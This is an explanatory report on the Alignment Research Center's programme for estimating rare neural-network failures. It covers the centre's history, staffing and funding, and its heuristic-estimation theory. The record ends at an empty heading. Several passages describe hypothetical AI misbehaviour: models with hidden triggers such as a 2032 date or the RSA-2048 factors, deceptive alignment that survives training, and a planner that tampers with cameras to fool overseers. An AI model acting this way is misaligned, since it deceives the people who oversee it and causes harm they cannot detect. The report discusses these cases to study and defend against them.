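# The Alignment Research Center's heuristic-arguments programme: a small theory team and its use of experiments

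## The Alignment Research Center and its research programme

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California. It uses mostly mathematics to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its researchers want to explain neural networks precisely enough that an algorithm could use the explanations to predict a network's behaviour, including behaviour too rare to appear in testing.

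Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021, having led alignment research at OpenAI since 2017. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he contributed there to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their outputs. ARC began as a one-person organisation with the stated goal of building a small theory team.

ARC first became known for a report published in December 2021, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report describes an AI system that predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planning algorithm that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The prediction model may then contain the information that the footage is false, while the people watching see nothing wrong. The problem is how to train the model to report that information. ARC's announcement,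 *ARC's first technical report*, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

For a while ARC also had a second team, ARC Evals, which tested the capabilities of advanced models and worked separately from the theory team. ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave, and that December it became an independent non-profit called METR. The theory team kept the name ARC. It had by then settled on one line of research, and it dropped most of the approaches in the 2021 report, as Jacob Hilton of ARC explained in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024).

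### Failures that testing misses

Developers mostly judge a model by running it on many inputs and checking the outputs. A model can do well on all of them and still do something terrible on an input nobody tried. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, used the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests in 2026 would miss the problem unless a tester happened to fake the date convincingly. A failure that is rare in testing can also become common later, since every input would carry the trigger once 2032 arrived.

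The usual remedy is adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make the model misbehave and training the misbehaviour away. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) discusses deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal, as a dangerous case in which this might fail. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the starker example of a hypothetical model that acts catastrophically when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. A tester who cannot factor the number cannot find the failure by trying inputs. ARC wants to be able to train the behaviour out without finding such an input.

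To do so, it needs the probability of a catastrophe, which it writes as E[C(M(x))]. Here x is an input drawn from some distribution D, M(x) is the model's output, and C is a "catastrophe detector", a system that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise. If a developer could estimate this probability accurately and with little compute, they could adjust the model to lower it while a competing process adjusts D to raise it. This would be adversarial training that doesn't require finding a specific catastrophic input.

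Even with better estimation, a model cleverer than the detector could fool it. ARC hopes to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look harmless for an unusual reason. No worked-out version exists. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account, ARC researcher Winer (2026) admits to not being able to say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. The team has mostly put the idea on hold and is working on estimation.

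### Three conditions, one in a million each

The obvious way to estimate the number is by sampling, which means running the model on randomly drawn inputs and averaging the results. If a failure has probability p, then N runs produce about Np failures, so a tester needs roughly 1/p runs to see even one. After a million runs without a failure, a tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. At that rate, a model that answers a billion requests would still produce about three thousand catastrophic failures.

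ARC's own example shows what knowledge of structure can buy. Suppose that someone has looked inside the detector and found that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and suppose further that the three are independent, so that one of them holding makes the others no more likely. Each holds on one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

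Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to get there. With the structure in hand, a million runs for each condition will do, or about three million in total. (These are rough figures for both methods. A million runs show a one-in-a-million event about once, and more than a third of the time they do not show it at all.)

Those three million runs are still samples, and the estimate uses structure only for the multiplication. ARC notes that understanding why each condition holds as often as it does could improve the estimate further. A fully mechanistic estimate is deduced from the model's structure, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but one of its illustrations makes the meaning fairly clear. A network reads n-bit inputs, and a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0. The network is then run on a hundred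 inputs and returns 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, because only a hundred of the 2ⁿ inputs have been checked and it has no structural reason to expect the same output from the rest. If the network really does always return 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator may not answer 1 until it has that explanation.

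For ordinary purposes, this is unreasonable when the hundred inputs are a random sample. ARC hopes that an estimator forced to find the reason for a behaviour will also find the reason for a behaviour that no sample contains. Its more precise conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that such an estimator, given a suitable explanation, can do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

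The estimate in the example assumes that the three conditions are independent. Suppose instead that one input in a billion contains a cue, perhaps a date, that switches on all three together. Each condition still holds on about one input in a million, so the three million runs look the same. Yet the probability of a catastrophe is now about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. The estimate therefore understates the risk, and a model with a hidden trigger would produce just this sort of error.

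### Arguments that can be overturned

ARC's response is to assume independence anyway and revise the estimate when someone finds a reason not to, an approach it calls the presumption of independence. In one of its examples, a circuit takes three random bits and computes (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃). Each bracket is true with probability 1/4, so if the two were independent, the whole expression would be true with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But x₂ appears in both brackets. If the first bracket is true, then x₂ is true, and the second bracket depends only on x₃. The corrected probability is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, which is exact.

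The estimate of 1/16 is a heuristic argument, meaning a reasoned estimate that, unlike a proof, further structure can overturn. People often reason this way. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives 1/10, and few mathematicians doubt it. ARC wants a formal version that a machine can apply to a neural network. Its 2023 recruitment notice, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, placed that goal in a two-by-two table beside two existing approaches.

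| | A person can follow it | A machine can check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Settles the matter** | | Formal proof |
| **Open to revision** | Mechanistic interpretability | Formal heuristic argument |

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network into parts that a person can understand. A formal heuristic argument is uncertain, like an interpretability explanation, but machine-readable, like a formal proof. An ordinary journal proof is certain and written for human readers.

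ARC argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that it is hard to prove a network safe because a proof must account for every way its parts could interact, even incidentally, and must assume the worst about each. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others tried writing proofs about a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) trained on a simple algorithmic task. They could prove a tight lower bound on its accuracy by checking every input, but this takes a very long proof. Shorter proofs that used the network's structure gave looser bounds. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same model that approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy. This is modest support for heuristic explanations, since it comes from one tiny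 model whose workings people already understood.

Interpretability researchers make the same kind of default assumption informally. When they trace how a neuron that detects early signs of a curve feeds one that detects whole curves, they assume, unless someone points one out, that no third neuron cancels the signal. Unlike them, ARC intends its explanations for an algorithm rather than a human reader, because it expects the structure of a large network to be too complex for anyone to follow. These explanations are formal objects that may be as large as the network itself and just as unreadable.

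The drawback is that a heuristic argument can be wrong without any visible flaw, as in the case of the hidden cue. ARC hopes to reach robust conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure. Whether this search can succeed in a large network depends on two claims about the world.

### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) wrote that ARC's plan rests mainly on two bets: that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and that finding good explanations for the behaviour of neural networks is tractable.

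The case for the existence of explanations comes from the record of mathematics and physics. A simulation of billiard balls, or a count of how often random numbers are prime, may give a result that is surprising at first. Christiano argued that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the result well enough for their analysis to agree approximately with the experiment. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a form of this belief the "no-coincidence principle". Machine learning is the exception. Nobody can predict from GPT-5.6's weights how often it will solve a certain kind of mathematics problem, although the rate is easy to measure. Christiano thinks machine learning differs from the earlier cases only in size, and that explanations very likely exist there too.

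One objection is that some of what a network contains has no deeper explanation. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because that is how people write, and no analysis of the weights will derive the fact from anything simpler. Hilton listed such empirical regularities among ARC's open subproblems in 2024. Winer's partial answer is to let the estimator learn facts about the data from samples, and to require mechanistic reasoning only about the model. Training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nobody has optimised the world's data in that way. This seems right, but the programme then assumes an explanation only for what the network does with its data, and someone still has to separate that from facts about the data itself.

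The bet on tractability is much riskier, and Christiano puts its odds at "less than 50-50". The bet is that explaining a behaviour takes not much more work than finding it. Mathematicians both find and explain phenomena by hand. Developers find the behaviours of neural networks by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights during training, and ARC hopes to find the explanations the same way. If that took as much computing as training, the developer's bill would double, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

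The analysis could take far more work, because a trained network's weights might hide how it works. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from the code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a finished network's weights hid its workings that well, analysing them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. The plan has little support so far. Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

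Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. The argument for pursuing them despite those odds is that he also sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and regards ARC's approach as the most promising single backup. There is also a significant chance that, if the approach is going to fail, ARC will know within six to twelve months.

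### Who could help

Adding people to a programme with that little time can speed up parallel work, which many people can do at once, but not serial work, whose steps must wait for earlier ones. If half of a project is serial, adding people can at most double its speed.

ARC has both kinds. Winer calls the design of mechanistic estimators for new types of network "extremely parallelizable", and imagines giving transformers to one academic, Turing machines to another and a problem from condensed-matter physics to a third. Working out how to handle real-world data currently requires too much background to delegate, although Winer thinks ARC could separate out parts of it with some effort. The academics Winer imagines are theorists, and a task that is easy to divide does not necessarily require experiments.

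Recruits also take up supervisors' time. In 2023 ARC's researchers worked mostly on their own but checked in with an adviser about twice a week, and ARC now lists only five full-time researchers, including Christiano, who could do the advising. A programme can be said to absorb a researcher if that person's work advances a result the programme needs and is worth more than the supervision it takes. A brilliant experiment would fail that test if it addressed a question ARC does not need answered, and a useful one would fail if supervising it took more of Hilton's or Christiano's time than doing it themselves.

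Much of the alignment field consists of empirical researchers, who train models, probe them and measure what they do. ARC has had very few of them for most of its existence. Can its programme use more, and if so, for which parts of the work?

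## The size of the team and who it hires

ARC's theory team had two researchers at the end of 2021 and has five now. Job adverts, tax returns and lists of mentors give a rough count for the years between. The earliest advert, *ARC is hiring!*, appeared on 14 December 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* page. US non-profits must make their tax returns public, and sites such as Grantable republish the figures. The mentor lists come from MATS, a fellowship programme that places junior researchers with established ones. Its *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* page names the ARC researchers who supervise a group of fellows there.

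| Date | Theory researchers | Names |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 2 | Paul Christiano, Mark Xu |
| 2023 | 3 permanent, 0–3 temporary | Christiano, Xu, Jacob Hilton |
| 2024 | at least 5 | Hilton, Xu, Eric Neyman, Victor Lecomte, David Matolcsi |
| Earlier in 2026 | 6, one of them a "research collaborator" | Hilton, Neyman, Lecomte, George Robinson, Wilson Wu, Mike Winer |
| Late 2026 | 5 | Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte, Wu, Winer |

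The 2024 figure is a minimum, because ARC had to list only its five best-paid employees besides the officers on the tax form. Figures for the whole organisation can overstate the theory team's size. Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center* page records that ARC reported 28 employees for 2023, but most of them must have worked on ARC Evals, the team that became METR. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, puts the whole research agenda at one to ten full-time equivalents.

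The team's size has barely changed since 2024, but its membership has. Wu, Winer and Christiano have joined the lists, Xu, Neyman and Matolcsi have dropped off them, and Robinson joined and later dropped off. Only Hilton and Lecomte are listed in both 2024 and late 2026. At that rate, ARC has to find about two researchers a year to stay at five, and each departure removes about a fifth of the team.

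Not everyone who leaves ARC leaves the field. Robinson now works independently and, according to MATS's *George Robinson* page, hopes to lead a research effort in London on the same agenda. Visitors and outside collaborators who aren't on ARC's staff list also do some of its research. On its blog, ARC credits one piece of work to a group that includes six named people, of whom only Robinson and Matolcsi appear in the table above.

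### Christiano's departure and return

In 2024 Christiano left to work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). There he worked on evaluating advanced models, including capabilities relevant to national security. His successor at ARC was Hilton, who has a doctorate in set theory and had worked at OpenAI on learning from human feedback, interpretability and scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size and data.

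Christiano stayed on ARC's board, a role that took a quarter of an hour a week according to the 2024 tax return. He was more involved than that over the whole period, since ARC's blog names him as a collaborator on research from before he came back. Even so, the team had lost the programme's founder, who was one of its three permanent members.

Christiano returned as executive director in the summer of 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that the organisation would "likely grow rapidly over the next few months". He planned to open a new hiring round for researchers in that time, but immediately advertised two other posts: an automation lead, to build tools for using AI in the research, and a chief of staff, to run hiring and operations and take on jobs such as fundraising that would otherwise fall to Christiano.

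The Alignment Research Center's team page does not yet show the planned rapid growth. It lists the five researchers and one operations employee, Harshita Khera. Apart from Christiano, the only visible addition to the full-time team is Winer, whom the earlier MATS list called a "research collaborator". This is weak evidence about whether the plan will work, since only a few months have passed and the page may not include recent hires.

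Christiano also spends one day a week at CAISI. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's own board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk of losing control of AI if it rose to the occasion, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices.

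He said that ARC's research would be his main focus for six months, but the chief of staff's job description suggests that he considers his time scarce.

### The ten-week trial

In its first hiring round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave candidates a two-hour remote interview and a day on site, with a longer trial if they could manage one. By 2023 ARC had added a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer-science puzzles and a half-hour non-technical call before the day on site. The published outline of the process included no machine-learning test.

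The trial has since become the usual way to join the team. In 2023 ARC offered visiting posts of one to three months to test whether a person would suit a permanent job, and it expected to invite about half of the visitors to stay. It thought it could skip the trial only for people with a clear research record. According to its current hiring page, ARC offers visiting posts all year, typically for ten weeks, and most of the team joined that way. Candidates who apply directly for a permanent post face "significantly higher requirements".

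A trial of this kind protects a small team from bad hires, but it takes a good deal of the team's time. If half of the visitors stay, each permanent hire takes an average of two visits, or twenty weeks of supervision, with about forty meetings at two check-ins a week. The supervision also supports the visitors' research, some of which ends up on ARC's blog. In 2023 ARC hosted five visiting researchers and hired two staff for the theory programme. That would fit the expected rate, although the two hires may not have been among the five visitors.

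Neyman took the same route more slowly, starting as an intern in 2022 and earning a researcher's salary by 2024. Winer was a postdoctoral physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton while working with ARC, and has since recruited others informally. One physicist met Winer at a workshop on AI and physics, took him to dinner when Winer came to give a talk, and spent two weeks at ARC in late 2025. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), the physicist's account of the visit, describes ARC as run much like an academic computer-science laboratory, with individual projects, regular meetings to get past obstacles, and long arguments about combinatorics at a whiteboard.

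ARC gave this visitor small problems that suited a background in statistical physics. Someone at ARC could therefore find part of the programme for a newcomer to work on at short notice, which is a good sign for growth, but a limited one. The visitor was already a trained theorist and was still puzzling over the problems after leaving.

### What the adverts ask for

The pay is good by academic standards. ARC has advertised salaries of $150,000 to $400,000. The researchers on its 2024 return, including Hilton, received between about $137,000 and $328,000, though the lower figures may cover only part of a year. ARC has never required applicants to have a record in AI alignment, but it has looked for a particular kind of theorist from the start.

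In December 2021 ARC looked for people who would enjoy proposing algorithms and then finding counterexamples to them, which was the method of its report on eliciting latent knowledge. It said that experience of "designing algorithms, proving theorems, or formalizing concepts" would help, as would a broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, but it did not mention experience of training models. In 2023 it said that a strong theoretical background mattered more than in the previous hiring round, because the research had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Most successful candidates still have a theoretical background, according to ARC's current hiring page. ARC now calls experience of empirical machine learning "a plus" but does not require it.

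ARC has also wanted recruits who can help choose the research questions. In 2021 it told applicants early hires would help define the research, and in 2023 it hoped new members would join the weekly discussion of priorities. Many good mathematicians prefer a problem that someone else has stated precisely, so this further reduces the pool of candidates.

The most detailed evidence on empirical researchers comes from two descriptions of ARC's stream that MATS published in 2026, both titled *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*. The earlier one dates from Hilton's time as executive director, and the later one from after Christiano's return.

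| | Under Hilton | After Christiano's return |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects | One of three kinds, beside theoretical and philosophical | "A smaller number" may involve some; most are theoretical |
| Basic machine-learning engineering | Preferred | Optional extra |
| Background in machine-learning theory or theoretical computer science | Preferred | Optional extra |
| Research without a formal problem statement | Essential | Preferred |

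ARC ranked engineering experience lower, but it moved a background in theory down by the same step, so it was probably relaxing the whole list rather than judging against experiments. The new description of the projects is stronger evidence of a shift towards theory. A fellow could reasonably have expected to choose an empirical project after reading the earlier page, but should expect from the later one to do theory, perhaps with some experiments.

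Experiments serve much the same purpose in both descriptions. In the earlier one, fellows would test ARC's algorithms in practice and use the results to improve them. In the later one, they would implement proposed algorithms to check how well they perform. In both cases, a theorist has to come up with the algorithm first. Both descriptions also require mathematics at the level of a strong undergraduate at a leading university, so a skilled engineer without it would not qualify. Robinson's separate London stream is theoretical too, and engineering experience is again optional.

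ARC has still run experiments. In its 2023 tax return, it reported "some proof of concept empirical experiments" within the theory programme, though it was advertising for theorists that year. The team could do this partly because Christiano and Hilton had both trained language models at OpenAI. They also run the organisation, so any experiment that needs their experience competes with their other work for their time.

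### Choice or constraint

In its first advert, ARC was already "hoping to grow significantly over the next few years", and it kept accepting applications after that round closed, as the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring alignment theory researchers* notes. The team grew from two researchers to three by 2023 and at least five by 2024, which is hardly the significant growth it had hoped for. The small size could be a choice, since ARC's founding aim was a small theory team, but neither its hiring pages nor Christiano's post explains why the team has stayed so small.

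ARC's clearest decision not to grow came in January 2024, when it paused hiring and said it expected to reopen in the second half of the year. It would not process expressions of interest until then. ARC gave no reason in the notice. One guess, based only on the timing, is that it had too much else to reorganise and too few people to supervise newcomers, since METR had become independent the month before and Christiano left for government the same year.

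Tax returns republished by Intellispect show that ARC hired six staff for evaluations in 2022, to do machine-learning research, software engineering and data generation. The theory programme took on three summer interns that year. By the end of 2023 the organisation had grown from 8 reported employees to 28, while theory had three permanent members when it advertised that summer. ARC could recruit quickly for empirical work, so the theory team was not held back by a general inability to raise money, run a payroll or attract applicants. Evaluations work is easier to divide, and many more people can do it.

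Money has probably not limited the team at its present size either. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave ARC $265,000 in March 2022 and another $1.25 million, over two years, that November. ARC's income exceeded its spending every year from 2021 to 2023, though not all of that money was available for theory. Founders Pledge, for instance, gave $1.85 million specifically for the evaluations team.

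In 2024 ARC spent $9.05 million and took in $5.22 million. Of that spending, $4.55 million was a grant to METR, which Kindora, a grants database, records as a "program spin-off". Without the grant, ARC would have spent about $4.5 million and had roughly $0.7 million left over.

Christiano would have to raise more money for ARC to grow rapidly. At the end of 2024 ARC had $3.7 million in assets, enough for about ten months at that year's rate of spending. Ten more researchers at $275,000 each, the middle of the advertised range, would add $2.75 million a year in salaries alone, more than half of ARC's 2024 income. Donors may well be willing to fund this growth, especially with Christiano back.

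It is harder to judge whether supervision limits the team's size, but mentors' available hours don't explain why it has only five full-time researchers. MATS fellows at ARC meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and often for two or three. Fellows also spend about a quarter of their time working with other people or learning about others' research. All five full-time researchers are mentors. If each always had one visitor, ARC could host about twenty-five a year for ten weeks each. If half of them stayed, the team would more than triple in a year.

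It may be harder to find enough problems that a newcomer can work on, and someone who knows the programme well enough to tell whether the answers are useful. In 2023 advisers broke research questions into subproblems for team members, which takes thought as well as meeting time. Winer could find a suitable problem for a fellow physicist. Finding one for an engineer who does not know the theory would probably take more work, and ARC has not said how often it has tried.

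The remaining explanation is that ARC has found few people whom it wants to keep and who want to stay. It has offered high salaries, required no background in alignment and kept visiting posts open all year, but it still has about as many researchers as it had in 2024. Turnover accounts for much of the lack of growth. The four people who dropped off the lists had all passed ARC's selection, and new recruits replaced them instead of enlarging the team. The lists don't show why they left or how many visitors turned down an offer.

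Time may now matter more than any of these. Christiano told Patel in November 2026 that the chance of superintelligence within a year was about one in three if development does not slow down (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). A ten-week trial takes up about a fifth of that year before a permanent job begins. MATS asks ARC's next fellows whether they might be interested in joining full-time by September 2027, ten months after the interview.

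## The theoretical core: estimating a network's behaviour without sampling

ARC's theorists have defined what counts as a good explanation and developed algorithms that estimate a network's average output. The definitions came first, and ARC has revised them several times since 2022.

### A program that accepts arguments

Logicians formalized mathematical proof so that a program can check it. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether heuristic arguments could be formalized in the same way. They began with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number below N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If x and x + 2 are prime independently of each other, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N.

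The same reasoning gives the same count for primes that differ by 1, which is badly wrong. One of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30 per cent. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime, but other effects lower the estimate.

Such arguments are common in number theory. The three authors looked at a random selection from Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in the field and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three-quarters of the conjectures. This judgement was informal, and they wanted to develop the formal standard it lacked.

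Their proposed standard is a program called a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity X and any set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and always returns a best guess, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ), whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. The estimator has to take the arguments together because any of them might undermine another.

Christiano and his co-authors listed six properties that a good estimator should have:

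- Its guess for a constant is that constant.
- Its guesses add up, so that the guess for X + Y is the guess for X plus the guess for Y.
- It respects proofs. Given a suitable version of a proof that X is at least 0, it never returns a negative guess for X.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change its guess.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments does not change its guess.
- Without any argument that connects X and Y, its guess for XY is the product of its guesses for X and Y.

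They knew of no estimator with all six. One natural candidate, which returns the midpoint of the narrowest range anyone has proved for X, gives inconsistent estimates. Suppose A and B are complicated quantities, each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The candidate returns 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products equals 1, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

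No estimator could improve its guess with every valid argument, so the authors did not require this. Suppose that A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and that the estimator guesses 0 for their sum. A proof that A = 1 moves the guess to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, and the correct proof has made the guess worse. Someone could deliberately choose such arguments to make the estimate less accurate.

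This research plan had a practical weakness because the six properties define what makes an estimator coherent but barely specify how accurate it should be or how long it may take. Eric Neyman later wrote that in this period ARC had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress".

### Counting surprise in bits

ARC's next idea was a way to score an explanation. The Alignment Research Center calls it surprise accounting, and the formula is

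total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

Both terms are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of calling a fair coin toss correctly. An explanation is surprising if it relies on many coincidences. The behaviour is still surprising if it would be unlikely even given the explanation.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its top and bottom halves take the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random but returns TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

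| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise of the behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin toss that happened to land on TRUE, which carries 1 bit of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs returns TRUE three-quarters of the time, so noticing the gate reduces the surprise per output to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves of the circuit tend to disagree, which raises the probability of TRUE to about 0.78. Describing that pattern takes 15 bits and reduces the total surprise by slightly more than 15. Adding the AND and OR gates to the explanation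 shows that the bottom half computes the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

ARC knew when to stop looking because it had built the circuit itself, choosing the top half at random and attaching its negation. More generally, it proposes comparing the total surprise with the amount of searching that produced the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. This gives a sensible answer to the old interpretability question of whether a lookup table can explain a network that has memorised facts. It can, if no other explanation has lower total surprise.

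The example is much easier to analyse than a neural network because a person can see the whole circuit and each gate is one of two kinds, which makes coincidences easy to count. For a trained network, someone would have to decide what its weights would have looked like by default. The score also reflects how well an explanation accounts for a behaviour that is already known. ARC wants to estimate quantities that nobody can measure, so it needed a standard of accuracy.

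### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted sampling as the standard for its mechanistic estimators to match. By then, according to Hilton, it had moved from experiments on language models to theory about simpler models. Let M_θ be a network with parameters θ. Averaging N random runs gives an expected squared error of Var[M_θ(x)]/N, where Var is the variance of a single output. With N = 1/ε² runs, for some chosen tolerance ε, the expected squared error is ε² Var[M_θ(x)]. ARC asks whether a mechanistic estimator can do as well with the same amount of computation.

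The first version of the principle in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* runs as follows. Every architecture M has an estimator G, and every setting of the parameters θ has an explanation π, at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every ε > 0

running time of G(θ, π, ε) = O(Time(M_θ)/ε²),

(G(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var_x[M_θ(x)],

and G is mechanistic. The O means "up to a constant factor". Apart from that factor, both bounds are exactly what sampling achieves.

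An explanation π can meet these requirements without revealing anything about how the network works. If the network's average output is 0.37, π can be the number 0.37, and the estimator can copy it. The explanation is then short, the estimator is fast and the error is zero.

ARC's repair is to give the network another input c, called the context, and to ask for the average over x when c is chosen at random. The context might be the part of an input that sets the topic, for instance, while x is everything else. The explanation has to be fixed before anyone draws c. The error bound becomes

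E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

Hard-coding the answers would now require a table with an entry for every context. For a context of 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ entries, far more than the length limit allows for any real network. If the context were only a few bits long, the table would fit and hard-coding would work again. The bound is an average over contexts because an explanation may not help with all of them. If c can encode any computer program, for example, no explanation written in advance will help with the worst context.

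ARC's argument for the principle starts from a circuit with 100 input bits. A crude argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true value is 0.49, and sampling takes about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. The difference may arise because several gates reuse the same inputs, which the explanation π can point out. Or it may arise because only ten of the bits matter and the circuit happens to return 1 on about 502 of their 1,024 combinations instead of 512. In that case the difference has no explanation beyond chance, but if π identifies the ten bits, the estimator can check all 1,024 cases and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the runs that sampling takes.

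If the estimator has time for only 512 of them, it has to assume that the rest split evenly. Its error is then only somewhat smaller than that of sampling, so ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling everywhere would easily beat it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano made the bolder conjecture that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem as computation increases.

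An explanation is useless if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version of the principle. A training algorithm, Train, turns a random seed s into parameters. The seed settles every random choice in the training run, so an explaining algorithm with the same seed can follow the whole run. This algorithm, Explain, has to produce π in at most a constant multiple of the training time. The bound is now an average over seeds as well:

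E_{c,s}[(G(Train(s), Explain(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{Train(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{Train(s)}(c, x)]].

This turns Christiano's bet on tractability into something close to a mathematical statement. The version without seeds is the special case where both algorithms have unlimited computing power, so training can find the worst possible parameters and the explainer can find the most helpful explanation.

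The estimator has to accept the explanation without verifying it. Suppose that training tries many random settings and keeps one whose average output is improbably high. The explaining algorithm has followed the training run, so it can report the high average, but the finished parameters contain no short proof of it. ARC considered requiring explanations that the estimator can verify, and concluded that this would multiply the running time by the number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, the estimator would need a billion times as much computation as sampling. The practical version therefore requires monitoring the training run, and someone who has only the finished weights could not use it.

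### What "mechanistic" rules out

The remaining condition, that G is mechanistic, still has no formal definition. A mechanistic estimator may not assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, and Winer extends this rule to every object, including the parts of a network. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general.

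Winer's example is to estimate the average of a function λ over the numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. The value λ(i) depends on how many prime factors i has, counting repeats. An even count gives +1 and an odd count gives −1. For instance, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1.

Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 520 with an even number of factors and 480 with an odd number, so the values of λ add up to 40. Sampling divides by the number checked and returns 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts by presuming that λ is +1 half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated, so its first guess for the average is 0. Each check replaces the guess for one number and leaves the guesses for the rest at 0. The estimator therefore divides the same total by all 2³⁰ numbers and returns 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

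Here the mechanistic answer is much better. If λ behaves like a series of coin tosses, its true average is about 0.00003 in size, while an estimate from a sample of 1,000 is typically off by 0.03. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the true average is roughly this small.

The mechanistic estimator could do terribly if its presumption were false. If nearly every number had an even number of prime factors, sampling would reveal this at once, while the mechanistic estimate would stay close to 0 until someone supplied a reason to change it. Winer accepts this, and argues that in such a case a heuristic argument would exist, which someone could supply as advice.

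The rule does allow an estimator to choose at random which numbers to check, provided it doesn't extrapolate from them. Winer adds a looser idea, which is to break a potentially dangerous object into pieces that are simple and unrelated to one another, so that they can't produce deception together. A single neuron is too simple to be deceptive, but examining neurons one at a time proves little, because deception would lie in how they interact.

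ARC believes its members have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide the research. That may be enough for a small team that talks every day, but it is awkward for outsiders. They can measure an algorithm's error and running time themselves, but they would have to ask ARC whether a hybrid algorithm counts as mechanistic. ARC's best algorithms for neural networks avoid this problem because they never run the network.

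### From one unit to a whole network

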